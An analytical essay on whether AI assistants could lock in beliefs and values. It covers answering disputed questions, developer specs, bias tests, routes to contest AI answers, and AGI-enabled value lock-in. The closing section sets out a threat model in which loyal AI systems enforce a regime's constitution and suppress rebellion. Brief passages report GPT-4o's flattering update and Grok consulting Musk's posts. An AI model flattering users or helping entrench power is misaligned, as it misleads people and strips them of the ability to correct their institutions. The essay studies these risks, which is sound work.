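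Sparrow's objection seems weaker against the Socratic version, because a good question can be useful whoever asks it. Vallor's is harder to answer, because consistency can take people far from their starting point only if they already hold the relevant principle. A slave owner who thought that suffering mattered only in people like himself could be consistent, and Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor would have helped him act on his principles.

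### Moral questions that technology forces

New technology can unsettle moral views even if nobody sets out to change them. Once ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had stopped working, doctors had to decide whether the patient was dead. In 1968 a Harvard committee proposed treating such patients as dead, and most American states eventually changed their laws. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. People would then face many questions like this at once, including what they owe to AI systems themselves.

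However, people forced to answer a new question may answer hastily, and their answer can last. In 1984 a British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that researchers not keep human embryos alive beyond 14 days, and Parliament made the limit law in 1990. At the time nobody could keep an embryo alive outside the body for that long, so the limit barely restricted research. By 2016 researchers could come close. The limit is still law, and whatever its merits, it has many more defenders than when the committee chose it. If AI raises a dozen such questions in a few years, people will probably ask their AI assistants for help, and the first default answers could become the ones everybody remembers.

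### Faster in some places, slower in others

The two sides of this argument often talk about different stages of change. After Warren and Marshall's first report on ulcers, it took four years to get strong evidence and another six for the official recommendation to follow. If AI had halved the first stage and left the second alone, the change would have taken eight years instead of ten. But if doctors' AI assistants had all kept recommending cimetidine until the official advice changed, and this had stretched the second stage from six years to nine, the change would have taken eleven years, and the cure would have come later even though the research went faster.

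AI's effect on how fast beliefs change probably differs by field. Mathematicians can test results easily and almost impartially, so faster research should change beliefs fairly directly once people have had time to read it. Medicine has good tests, but they take years. In a dispute over a whole framework, people disagree about which test to use, and AI that makes everyone more productive within the current framework could leave fewer people with a reason to look outside it.

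People have no agreed way to test values, so values could easily stay the same while science advances quickly. In the next ten years, biologists using AI might learn far more about what pigs feel. An AI assistant could accurately report each finding within a week and still end every answer about eating pork by calling it a personal choice.

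## How should an assistant answer questions that are still unsettled?

Calling eating pork a personal choice takes a side, even though it sounds neutral. Hardly anybody calls beating a dog a personal choice, because they think the dog's interests count, and people disagree about whether a pig's interests count in the same way. A developer who wants an assistant to leave such a question open first has to work out what kind of question it is.

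### Four kinds of question

"Is it wrong to eat pork?" contains at least four questions. One is whether pigs feel pain. It is settled that they do, and an assistant should simply say so. Another is whether eating unprocessed pork gives people bowel cancer. That is an unresolved empirical dispute, because researchers broadly agree on what would count as evidence but don't have enough of it.

Two people who agree on every fact about pig farming could still disagree about how much a pig's suffering matters compared with a farmer's income or a good dinner, because that is a dispute about values. A dispute about whether pig farming is "cruel" can be partly about what the word means. One person might call all avoidable suffering cruel, while another uses the word only for people who enjoy causing it. These two might still agree on what happens in the barn, and even on what the law should be.

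An assistant can easily misjudge whether a question is settled. Until 1973 the American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a mental disorder, so an assistant in 1970 would probably have treated "Is homosexuality an illness?" as a settled medical question. Evidence contributed to the change, but psychiatrists also disagreed about what "disorder" means. Those who wanted the change said a disorder had to cause distress or impair someone's life. In 1974 the association's members voted on the decision, and 58% of those voting upheld it.

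### Three answers about red meat

Suppose somebody asks whether red meat causes bowel cancer. An assistant could give a flat verdict of "yes", or it could give an even list of views, saying that some experts think it does, others think the evidence is weak, and the user should talk to a doctor.

A fuller answer could also start with a verdict, that red meat probably raises the risk of bowel cancer slightly. People who eat more red meat get the disease somewhat more often, and in 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as a probable cause. If the link is causal, eating 100 grams a day would raise a typical lifetime risk from about 4% to just under 5%. The best dissent comes from an international panel that reviewed the studies in 2019 and thought the evidence too weak to advise people to cut down, partly because people who eat a lot of meat differ from others in many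 ways. The answer would include those dates and add that a long randomized trial of diets could change the verdict, though it would be hard to run.

An assistant can hide doubt by stating one answer to an unsettled question as certain, but giving each side equal space also misleads people because it hides how much doubt there is. Equal space does the most damage when the science is settled. In a 2016 experiment, Derek Koehler gave people the number of economists on a panel who agreed and disagreed with various claims. Those who also read a comment from one economist on each side saw less difference between the claims that nearly all the economists accepted and those that divided them, even though they had the exact numbers. An assistant that gives the germ theory of disease and its deniers a paragraph each would probably mislead people in the same way.

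A fuller answer about ulcers in 1985 would still have given acid as the cause, but it could also have described the kind of trial that would change that conclusion. This would have helped a researcher and given the patient only one more sentence to read.

The fuller answer on red meat takes about 100 words, though, and most people deciding what to have for dinner don't want to read that much about diet studies. A string of "may" and "might" is worse, because it tires readers without telling them what is uncertain. The assistant can give the verdict first and decide how much to add based on how much the user has at stake.

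A dispute about values, such as whether it is wrong to eat pork, needs a different answer, because no body of evidence shows how much pigs matter. The assistant can still give the relevant facts, the best case for each side, and the premise the sides disagree about. On pork, they might disagree about whether an animal's suffering counts for less because of its species.

### What developers ask for

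On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that models should still approach questions objectively. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because it seems to be what the person wants to hear. In one of OpenAI's examples, described in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, someone who has told ChatGPT that they are a committed Democrat should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court ruling, unless they ask for a partisan view.

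That example is fairly easy. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

The 2025 versions of the Spec told models to give each view attention according to how widely people accept it and how much evidence supports it. Acceptance and evidence usually agree, but they diverge during a consensus reversal, as they did over the cause of ulcers around 1990. For a new moral view, people can measure little besides acceptance, so a model following this rule would give the view little space until it had spread.

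Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets a similar default. Claude should try to represent multiple perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus" and show "professional reticence" about its own opinions on subjects like abortion. But Anthropic also wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence, even where official scientific or government bodies take a different view. It counts deliberately vague answers as "epistemic cowardice" and lists "wishy-washy" responses and needless caveats as faults. Businesses that build products on Claude can turn off the balanced perspectives, for instance so students can practise debating.

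When an assistant withholds its opinion, it can be hard to tell from outside whether it is being reticent or cowardly. For example, Claude might give a user several views on eating pork without offering its own. This is reticence if it has described the arguments accurately, but if it has made a weak argument sound as good as a strong one to avoid annoying somebody, it has broken the honesty rule.

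xAI's published prompts for Grok have changed often. In July 2025, after reporters found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's posts before answering divisive questions, xAI told it to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. For controversial questions, it also told Grok to search for sources representing all sides. Google's published overview of its Gemini app promised several perspectives on subjective topics unless the user asks for a particular one. All four companies therefore ask for some kind of balance, at least in texts they have published at some point.

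### Who decides what counts as settled

A rule that depends on consensus requires someone to decide whose agreement counts and whether a consensus exists. In 1700, most people with any say in public life in the British colonies accepted slavery, so an assistant applying a test of moral consensus could have treated the matter as settled. Anthropic tries to guard against this by asking Claude to treat ethics as an open field of inquiry and to avoid contributing to a "homogenization of views".

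Anthropic wrote the rules, though, and the people affected by them had no vote. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic consulted more than a dozen outside reviewers, including a California judge and a Vatican official. One of them, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, pointed out that Anthropic itself accepts that its constitution doesn't flow "from the governed". Anthropic also uses some narrower guidelines for training and may not publish them widely.

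The model then applies the rules. Anthropic uses Claude to write training conversations based on the constitution and to rank possible responses. So a good many decisions about what is settled probably come from Claude's reading of words like "consensus", with no person looking at the particular question. (How outsiders could appeal against such a decision is a separate matter.)

The published rules also don't guarantee that models will follow them. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec. Neerav Kingsland of Anthropic told the Harvard audience that he wouldn't claim Claude follows the constitution every time.

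### Ambiguity collapse

Disputes about what a word means are the easiest to miss, because an assistant can settle one without seeming to take a position. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a word has several legitimate interpretations and a model picks one, bypassing the discussion in which people would normally work out the meaning.

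One of their examples is an American insurance case that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT, which said it can. Other prompts produced the opposite answer. A judge would normally compare the possible definitions, choose one and publish reasons that a lawyer could challenge in the next case, but ChatGPT's answer read like a report of what the word means.

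If many people reuse a model's interpretation, it can become the convention, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call "interpretive lock-in". Suppose social scientists have a model label a million posts as "toxic" or not. The model has to draw the line somewhere, later researchers treat its labels as the truth, and anybody who wants to draw the line elsewhere has to label the posts again. The same could happen to "cruel". If assistants always took it to mean "in breach of animal welfare law", a campaigner who called a legal farm cruel would seem to be misusing the word. Campaigners often succeed by getting people to apply an old word to something new, so they would lose one of their main methods.

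Courts can avoid settling a question too early, for example by deciding only the case in front of them. An assistant could similarly name the two or three readings that matter and give an answer for each.

The argument is conceptual, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't measure whether AI has narrowed the meaning of any word. They accept that a model often has to choose one reading to be useful. Someone who asks for "a healthy breakfast" wants a meal suggestion without a discussion of what "healthy" means. Dictionaries and courts fix meanings too, but a model can apply the same reading in millions of conversations without anyone being named as responsible for it.

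Developers' rules contain the same kind of words. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite research by He and colleagues, who had a panel of models judge scenarios under Anthropic's principles. The models disagreed about what counts as humanity's benefit in 85% of the scenarios, and He and colleagues want to tighten the rules until the disagreement goes away. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think the models disagree because reasonable people would, and that agreement might be more worrying because it would hide the choice between interpretations. I agree with Gur-Arieh and colleagues about words like "benefit", though a developer can't ship a model that has no working interpretation of its rules.

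### The companies' tests of even-handedness

In October 2025 OpenAI published a test of political bias with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model graded the answers for faults such as expressing personal political opinions, covering one side more fully, or dismissing the user's view. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% better than their predecessors and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias.

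Most ChatGPT answers have nothing to do with politics, so that percentage is bound to be small. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's share were similar, 0.01% of all answers would be about 0.17% of the political ones, which is still low. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to the rubric instead, because the grader has to decide what "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage" mean, and political traditions disagree about both.

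Anthropic released its own test a month later, with 1,350 pairs of requests that differed only in their political side, such as requests to argue for each party's health policy. A model passed a pair if it helped equally well with both requests. Of the models tested, all now old, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Claude did the grading, but using GPT-5 as a check gave similar results.

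The highest scores differ by too little to mean much. The bigger problem for lock-in is that the pairs mostly follow the main divide in American politics. A model could score 100% while leaving out every view that neither party holds. This kind of neutrality favours the existing sides, much as the chatbots in the Waterloo study favoured existing policies. A better test would include positions with little support and check whether the model can state them in a form their supporters would accept.

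In an independent 2025 study, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left, and both Republicans and Democrats perceived this slant. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people saw less slant and were slightly more interested in using them. But if the evidence on a question favours one party's position, an accurate answer will look slanted to many readers, and a developer who trains a model to avoid that impression will create false balance.

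### Do doubts and counter-arguments change what people do?

An assistant that expresses uncertainty can make people rely less on its wrong answers. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the AI less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

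Expressing doubt doesn't have to reduce trust much, either. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Giving a range with a number reduced trust only slightly, and less than a vague verbal warning that the number might be wrong. So an answer about a cancer risk will probably lose less trust if it gives the range than if it calls the science "uncertain".

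Counter-arguments seem to help too, though perhaps no more than the sources would. Chenglei Si and colleagues (2024) had 80 online workers check factual claims. People given ChatGPT's explanation trusted it too much when it was wrong. Giving people explanations of why the claim might be true and why it might be false reduced this problem, but they did no better overall than people who only read passages from a search. Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2023) found that 204 participants were better at spotting bad reasoning when AI feedback was phrased as a question about the reasoning than when it stated what was wrong.

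All of these studies measured judgements made within minutes. They don't show whether someone who gets such answers for a year is more willing to change their mind when the evidence changes, which is what matters for lock-in.

Users may not reward developers for any of this. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues (2024) examined the human ratings that developers use in post-training and found that raters tended to mark down answers that expressed uncertainty. A model trained on such ratings learns to sound sure. On the other hand, people don't always ask for a verdict. Only about 0.01% of the American conversations in Anthropic's analysis asked whom or what to vote for, and people more often asked things like where candidates stand on an issue. (Some of them may have expected a refusal.)

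Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest letting users switch between a best guess and a list of alternatives. This would spare people unwanted hedges, but few users look past the first answer. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of Google searches with an AI summary, compared with 15% of searches without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary in about 1% of searches that had one. If the strongest opposing view appears only behind a link or a button, most people will never read it, so the answer itself has to include at least a sentence of it.

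## How could people challenge a disputed AI answer and get it changed?

An assistant that describes disputes fairly will still get some of them wrong, and the people who notice usually have no influence over the developer. Contestability means that affected people can challenge an answer, have the challenge judged, and see the answer changed if they are right. A working appeal has six parts. Other users need to know that someone disputes the answer. The person objecting needs standing, a recognised right to object. Someone independent of the developer has to judge the objection, by a standard that both sides know in advance. If the objection succeeds, the correction has to reach the model, so that it applies however people word the question. The objection and the reasons for the decision have to go into a public record.

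### The case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Holmen, who lives in Trondheim, Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year sentence (Fortune, 2025).

He found out only because he asked ChatGPT about himself. A neighbour or employer who asked about him wouldn't have been told that the answer was disputed, because ChatGPT doesn't mark answers that people have objected to.

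Holmen did have standing under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which also applies in Norway. It requires data about people to be accurate and lets them have errors corrected. An independent body, the data protection authority, could also rule on his complaint. The Vienna privacy group noyb filed the complaint in Norway on 20 March 2025, and by the end of June the Irish authority had taken it over. Twenty months after the filing, noyb still listed the case as pending.

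The legal standard is accuracy, but lawyers are still working out how it applies to text that an AI invents. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that a false output counts as personal data only if it looks factual rather than fictional.

ChatGPT's answer about Holmen changed without a ruling. ChatGPT began searching the web and stopped calling him a murderer, but noyb says the false information is still in the system, according to TRT World's *ChatGPT cooks up 'horror story', faces complaint*. Most of the public record is noyb's own log of the case. OpenAI doesn't appear to publish a list of challenged answers.

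Holmen had legal standing, someone to judge his complaint, however slowly, and a rough standard to judge it by. A historian who thinks ChatGPT is wrong about a strike in 1919 has none of these, because the law protects people only from false statements about themselves. Most of the answers that matter for lock-in are about the world, and nobody has a legal right to have those corrected.

### Buttons, regulators and courts

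Users can press the thumbs-down button to tell the developer they are unhappy with an answer, but they don't get a ruling on whether it was wrong. Developers can train models on these ratings in bulk, which rewards answers people like, not necessarily correct ones. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had started flattering people. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

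The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), which is mainly about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, describes how OpenAI handled formal requests for corrections. If OpenAI could verify that a false statement was about the person complaining, it considered the case individually. If it couldn't fix the error, it put the person's details on a blocklist to keep them out of ChatGPT's answers. The Canadian regulators thought this left gaps, especially for people who couldn't prove that a statement was about them.

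OpenAI told the regulators that it can't yet "untrain" a model, because what the model has learned is spread over billions of weights. It has since found a way to block individual details about public figures, and it can make ChatGPT more likely to search the web when somebody asks about a person who has requested a correction. These measures change the answers without changing what the model learned. Blocking suits a false claim that someone was convicted of murder, but it would be a bad remedy for a disputed account of a massacre, because users could no longer get any account of it from the model.

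Regulators are also much slower than developers. One person asked OpenAI in June 2023 what data it held about them, and complained to the Dutch data protection authority that October. The complaint took six months to reach the Irish Data Protection Commission (2026), which issued its decision in 2026. By then OpenAI had retired both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The EU's AI Act includes a right to an explanation, set out in its current form in the European Commission's *Article 86*. People can use it when an organisation has made a decision about them using certain high-risk AI systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they think harm their health, safety or rights. A person whose bank refused a loan because of an AI credit score could ask what part the score played, but the right doesn't entitle them to a correction. Someone who asks ChatGPT about eating meat can't use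 this right, because nobody has made a decision about them. The right may also apply to few decisions yet, since the rules for these systems don't start until 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

Courts can award damages for false statements that harm a reputation, but American cases haven't settled when an AI developer is liable. In May 2025 a Georgia court dismissed the radio host Mark Walters's suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT falsely telling a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that the court relied on ChatGPT's warnings that it makes mistakes and on the journalist's admission that he hadn't believed the claim. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, points out that if such warnings are enough, similar suits will fail.

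Some people and companies have sued over false AI answers. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to proceed with his suit over what Google's Bard had said about him, including false accusations of sexual assault. She applied ordinary defamation law and left the new questions about AI for later, according to Claims Journal (2026). In Minnesota, the solar company Wolf River Electric is seeking more than $100 million from Google. Google's AI Overview had said that the state's attorney general was suing the company, and customers cancelled contracts. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that a federal court sent that case back to the state courts in January 2026. A large award would give developers a reason to prevent such errors, but also to have their models avoid saying anything critical about people who can afford lawyers.

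### How Wikipedia handles disputes

Wikipedia has all six parts for its articles, which all readers share. Anyone can object on an article's talk page, where editors discuss changes in public, and a banner can warn readers that the article's accuracy or neutrality is disputed. Wikipedia's standard is that a claim likely to be challenged needs a citation to a reliable published source, and that editors should give each viewpoint space according to its prominence in such sources.

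Two Wikipedia editors who can't agree may ask a third for an opinion, or open a "request for comment", which invites the whole community to take part and usually lasts about a month. An uninvolved editor can then close the discussion, and is supposed to weigh the arguments rather than count votes. An elected Arbitration Committee deals with persistent misconduct but doesn't decide what an article should say. Editors who undo other people's changes to a page more than three times in 24 hours risk a temporary block. A correction reaches every reader as soon as somebody makes it, and the page history keeps the old version.

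The sourcing rule makes Wikipedia hard to manipulate but slow to accept new findings. The historian Timothy Messer-Kruse spent years studying the trial that followed the 1886 Haymarket bombing in Chicago. The Wikipedia article said the prosecution offered no evidence connecting the defendants with the bombing, though prosecution witnesses had testified about bombs that one defendant made. When Messer-Kruse removed the claim, other editors restored it and told him that Wikipedia follows the majority of reliable sources. The article improved after he described the dispute in the *Chronicle of Higher Education* in 2012.

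People can also use this procedure to challenge AI answers indirectly. An assistant that searches the web will often find the Wikipedia article, so correcting the article may work better than writing to the developer.

### How Community Notes scores a correction

In Community Notes, a system on the social network X (formerly Twitter), volunteers write notes correcting other people's posts and rate the notes as helpful or not. An early version attached a note to a post if 84% of the note's ratings were "helpful", so a large enough group on one side could publish any note it liked.

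Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, replaced this rule with a model that predicts how user *u* will rate note *n*:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how lenient the rater is. The rater's viewpoint is *f*ᵤ and the note's is *f*ₙ, so their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. The algorithm estimates these numbers from the ratings alone, with no survey of raters' politics. The note's score is *i*ₙ, the support that neither leniency nor shared viewpoint explains.

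Suppose raters on the left have viewpoint −1, those on the right have +1, everyone is equally lenient and *μ* is 0.5. A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. All 38 raters on the left find a note helpful, and both raters on the right find it unhelpful. Fitting these ratings requires 0.5 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 1 and 0.5 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 0, so *f*ₙ = −0.5 and *i*ₙ = 0.

A second note gets 20 raters from each side, and 19 on each side find it helpful. Now both expressions have to equal 0.95, so *f*ₙ = 0 and *i*ₙ = 0.45. Both notes have 95% support and would have passed the old rule. The published algorithm has generally required a score of at least 0.40, so only the second note would appear. (The real calculation also pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings.)

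Most Community Notes are never rated "helpful" or "not helpful". Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that of human-written notes with enough ratings, 10.4% reach "helpful" status, 9.0% reach "not helpful", and the rest stay undecided. Notes do seem to work when they appear. Miller and colleagues cite research in which reposts fell by 46% after a post received a note.

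Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose Community Notes, though only people rate them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, a 2025 proposal, had recommended this arrangement. In June 2026, X's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes that reached helpful status while using only 22% of the ratings. When another writer proposed a note on the same post, X's AI writer had proposed one first 60% of the time. It also extended coverage, since 42% of the posts with a helpful note had no human-written proposal. But 30% had no AI proposal, so people were still finding errors that the AI writers missed. These figures come from Miller and colleagues, who work for the company that runs the system, though its notes and ratings are public.

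The AI writer learns from what raters liked before. It drops drafts that resemble rejected notes, and it can delete a note after three or four ratings if it predicts with confidence that the note will fail. This saves volunteers' time, but an accurate note that most people aren't ready to accept could disappear before many of them have seen it.

X has also tried something closer to an appeal. In February 2026 it introduced notes that an AI drafts and then revises when people object. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) examined all 19,146 versions of these notes up to early May in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. The AI mostly accepted factual corrections and extra context, but rarely accepted subjective judgements about whether a post needed a note. Objections to a draft's main claim improved the notes most. But these notes reached helpful status less often than notes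 written only by people or only by AI, largely because too few people rated them.

### Giving the public a say in the rules

People could also influence answers in advance by helping to set the rules that shape them. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for an AI. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers kept the statements that had support across groups with different opinions and trained a small model on them. These rules overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own. The model was about as capable as one trained on the company's rules and showed less social bias. Anthropic later added one principle from the project, on respect for disabled people, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

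OpenAI funded ten experiments in public input the same year. In August 2025 it reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to rank answers to value-laden questions and compared their preferences with its Model Spec. It adopted some but not all of the changes this suggested. In both projects the company chose the questions and decided what to do with the results. Participants had no way to object later that a particular answer broke the rule they had voted for.

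### Campaigns, governments and majorities

Any appeal system attracts people who want to win whether or not they are right. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note correcting one of its false claims. The note was rated helpful within about three hours but lost that status after about a day. The request may not have caused the change, but the reporters found at least twenty similar requests from this channel and another. The scoring formula helps against campaigns by people with similar viewpoints, but it helps less if they first disguise their viewpoints by how they rate other notes.

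A lawsuit can also give the person suing influence over much more than the disputed statement. Before he sued Google, Starbuck sued Meta because its chatbot had falsely placed him at the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. As part of the settlement, Meta made him an adviser on political bias in its AI.

Governments can present pressure as an ordinary complaint. In February 2024 an Indian minister said that Gemini's answer to whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi is a fascist had broken the country's rules for online services, and Google said it had worked quickly to address the problem. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general used consumer protection law to demand documents from four companies because their chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Officials are sometimes right about errors, so they should be able to object, but through the same public procedure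 as everybody else, with a judge they don't appoint.

The number of answers would make appeals hard to handle. OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT received 2.5 billion prompts a day. If one in a million led to an appeal, there would be 2,500 appeals a day, whereas Miller and colleagues' figures imply that X as a whole produces roughly 250 helpful notes a day. Nearly every answer is also worded differently, so an appeal would have to be about a claim, such as "the prosecution offered no evidence", and one ruling would have to cover every answer that repeats it. A developer could have its model check a public list of these rulings before answering, much as it now searches the web. Researchers could then ask the model the same question a hundred times to see whether the correction had worked.

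No procedure based on agreement can reliably recognise a truth that nearly everybody rejects. The Community Notes formula removes the effect of disagreement between the usual sides, but it can't correct an error that both sides share. If doctors of every political view had rated a 1985 note saying that bacteria cause ulcers, and 10% on each side had found it helpful, its score would have been −0.4. A judge who followed the published sources, as Wikipedia's editors do, would also have rejected it.

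An appeal can still be useful to people who lose it. They could ask for the answer to mention the dispute, which requires less proof than reversing it. The judge could also record the losing argument and what evidence would reopen the case. Barry Marshall would probably have lost in 1985. But if the judge had named a controlled trial as the missing evidence, Marshall could have appealed again in 1988, six years before the official advice changed.

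## When could a locked-in belief or value still be undone?

An appeal can succeed only while somebody can change the answer and might be willing to. Some researchers think advanced AI could remove that possibility for values, because whoever holds power could have machines enforce their values for as long as civilisation lasts.

### How machines could preserve a constitution

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the most detailed case for this in *AGI and Lock-in*. They define lock-in as an event that reduces uncertainty about how a feature of the world will turn out in the long run, leaving far fewer outcomes with more than a trivial probability. Suppose five rules about the treatment of animals each have a 20% chance of prevailing. Then one country wins a war, and its rule now has a 96% chance while the others have 1% each. That counts as lock-in, even if the winner's rule takes a century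 to spread.

Unlike hard lock-in, this definition covers rulers who could change a rule but almost certainly won't. The paper concedes that the definition treats a rash decision the same as the settled view of a society that has thought hard and would still listen to an argument.

The paper assumes the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. No current system can do this. The paper argues that AGI would make permanent institutions feasible, without claiming that anyone will build them. Suppose a government that dominates the world adopts a constitution under which farm animals are property, and wants this clause to hold forever.

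The government has to preserve what the clause means, and a written text does that badly. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible how it applies to ventilators, for example. But an AI could discuss the clause with its drafters for years and then judge cases they never imagined. The government can keep several copies of this AI and repair damage by majority vote. If each copy has a 1% chance of an error at a given place, and the errors are independent, a majority of three copies will be wrong there about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001%. Keeping the copies on different continents prevents a single fire from destroying them all.

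It also needs AI systems that really pursue the constitution's aims, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant government would find this easier than today's developers do, because it wouldn't need systems more capable than people, and it could ban competing ones and so test its own slowly and at great expense.

Even a loyal system might drift, because it has to keep learning about the world, and what it learns could change its values. Suppose breeders produce pigs that can use simple language, and the AI that has run the farms for fifty years concludes that these pigs aren't property. The government could start fresh copies of the original AI, brief each one differently and have them compare their conclusions. If the copies reject the farm AI's view, the government would reset the farm AI. If the copies can't agree, the government could ban the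 pigs and any discussion of them. A value system could survive this way even if it made no sense, as long as the government stopped people from doing philosophy.

Finally, the government has to prevent rebellion. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If loyal AI systems do the policing and run the power stations, a general strike won't hurt the government. Surveillance would also be cheap. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight chips that together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain.

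Finnveden and colleagues are fairly confident about storage and defence, but less confident about loyalty and drift. They think such a society could last millions of years on Earth, especially if it gave up economic growth and new technology.

### Rulers who don't die and successors who don't disagree

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares restarting the original AI to bringing back the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. He also describes several other ways values could persist.

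Locked-in values could be harder to undo if rulers lived longer. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Bryan Caplan, who thinks that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind into a computer in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with further copies. Longer life without the copies might matter less. *AGI and Lock-in* also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most dictators lose power in other ways first.

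Rulers could also design the minds that come after them. Most future minds may be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and parents may one day be able to choose some of their children's preferences. A government that designed its citizens to approve of it wouldn't need to watch them. Values could also be locked in without a dictator if everyone gave the minds they created the moral views of the day. MacAskill suspects that moral progress needs new people whose views nobody has fixed in advance, though the evidence on whether change depends on new generations is mixed.

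People might make their own beliefs permanent. A believer who could edit their own mind might remove their capacity to doubt, and others might feel pressure to do the same to prove their loyalty.

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This doesn't mean that values have a one-in-three chance of freezing, because a partial shift in the odds could produce the same fall. Suppose the future will turn out either good (1) or bad (0), with equal chances, so that the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It would fall by a third on average if this century had a one-in-three chance of settling the outcome completely and otherwise changed nothing. It would also fall by a third if this century were certain to shift the odds to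 about 79 to 21 in either direction.

MacAskill gives no calculation for the figure, and he isn't confident that the events he describes will happen. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the paper, he puts the chance of an "intelligence explosion" starting within ten years at more than one in three. If one started, the technologies he worries about would arrive in quick succession.

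### Would anything stay that stable?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that an immortal power would keep its values. Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change. Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* describes how software decays even though it doesn't age. As programmers keep adding features and adapting it to new hardware, its parts come to depend on one another, and each change takes more work than the last until somebody rewrites the whole system. Laws seem to become tangled in a similar way. Hanson also cites a 2023 study of premodern states by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. A world government could decay like this even without an invader.

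Unlike the people in firms and nations, who retire and disagree, an archived AI wouldn't change and could be restarted to explain what it originally meant. But the organisation around it could still become unmanageable. A government could slow this decay by stopping the world from changing, which Finnveden and colleagues treat as an extreme option. That would be dangerous if the government had rivals, because one that kept developing would overtake it. Decay might not free anybody either, since a failing world government could still be strong enough to suppress a replacement.

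Hanson later conceded that he had overlooked the most worrying case, a competent world government with bad goals. *Beware Competent World Govt* considers futarchy, a system he favours in which people vote on goals and betting markets choose the policies. A world futarchy that aimed to preserve itself and please its residents might prevent rivals from arising while humanity slowly dwindled.

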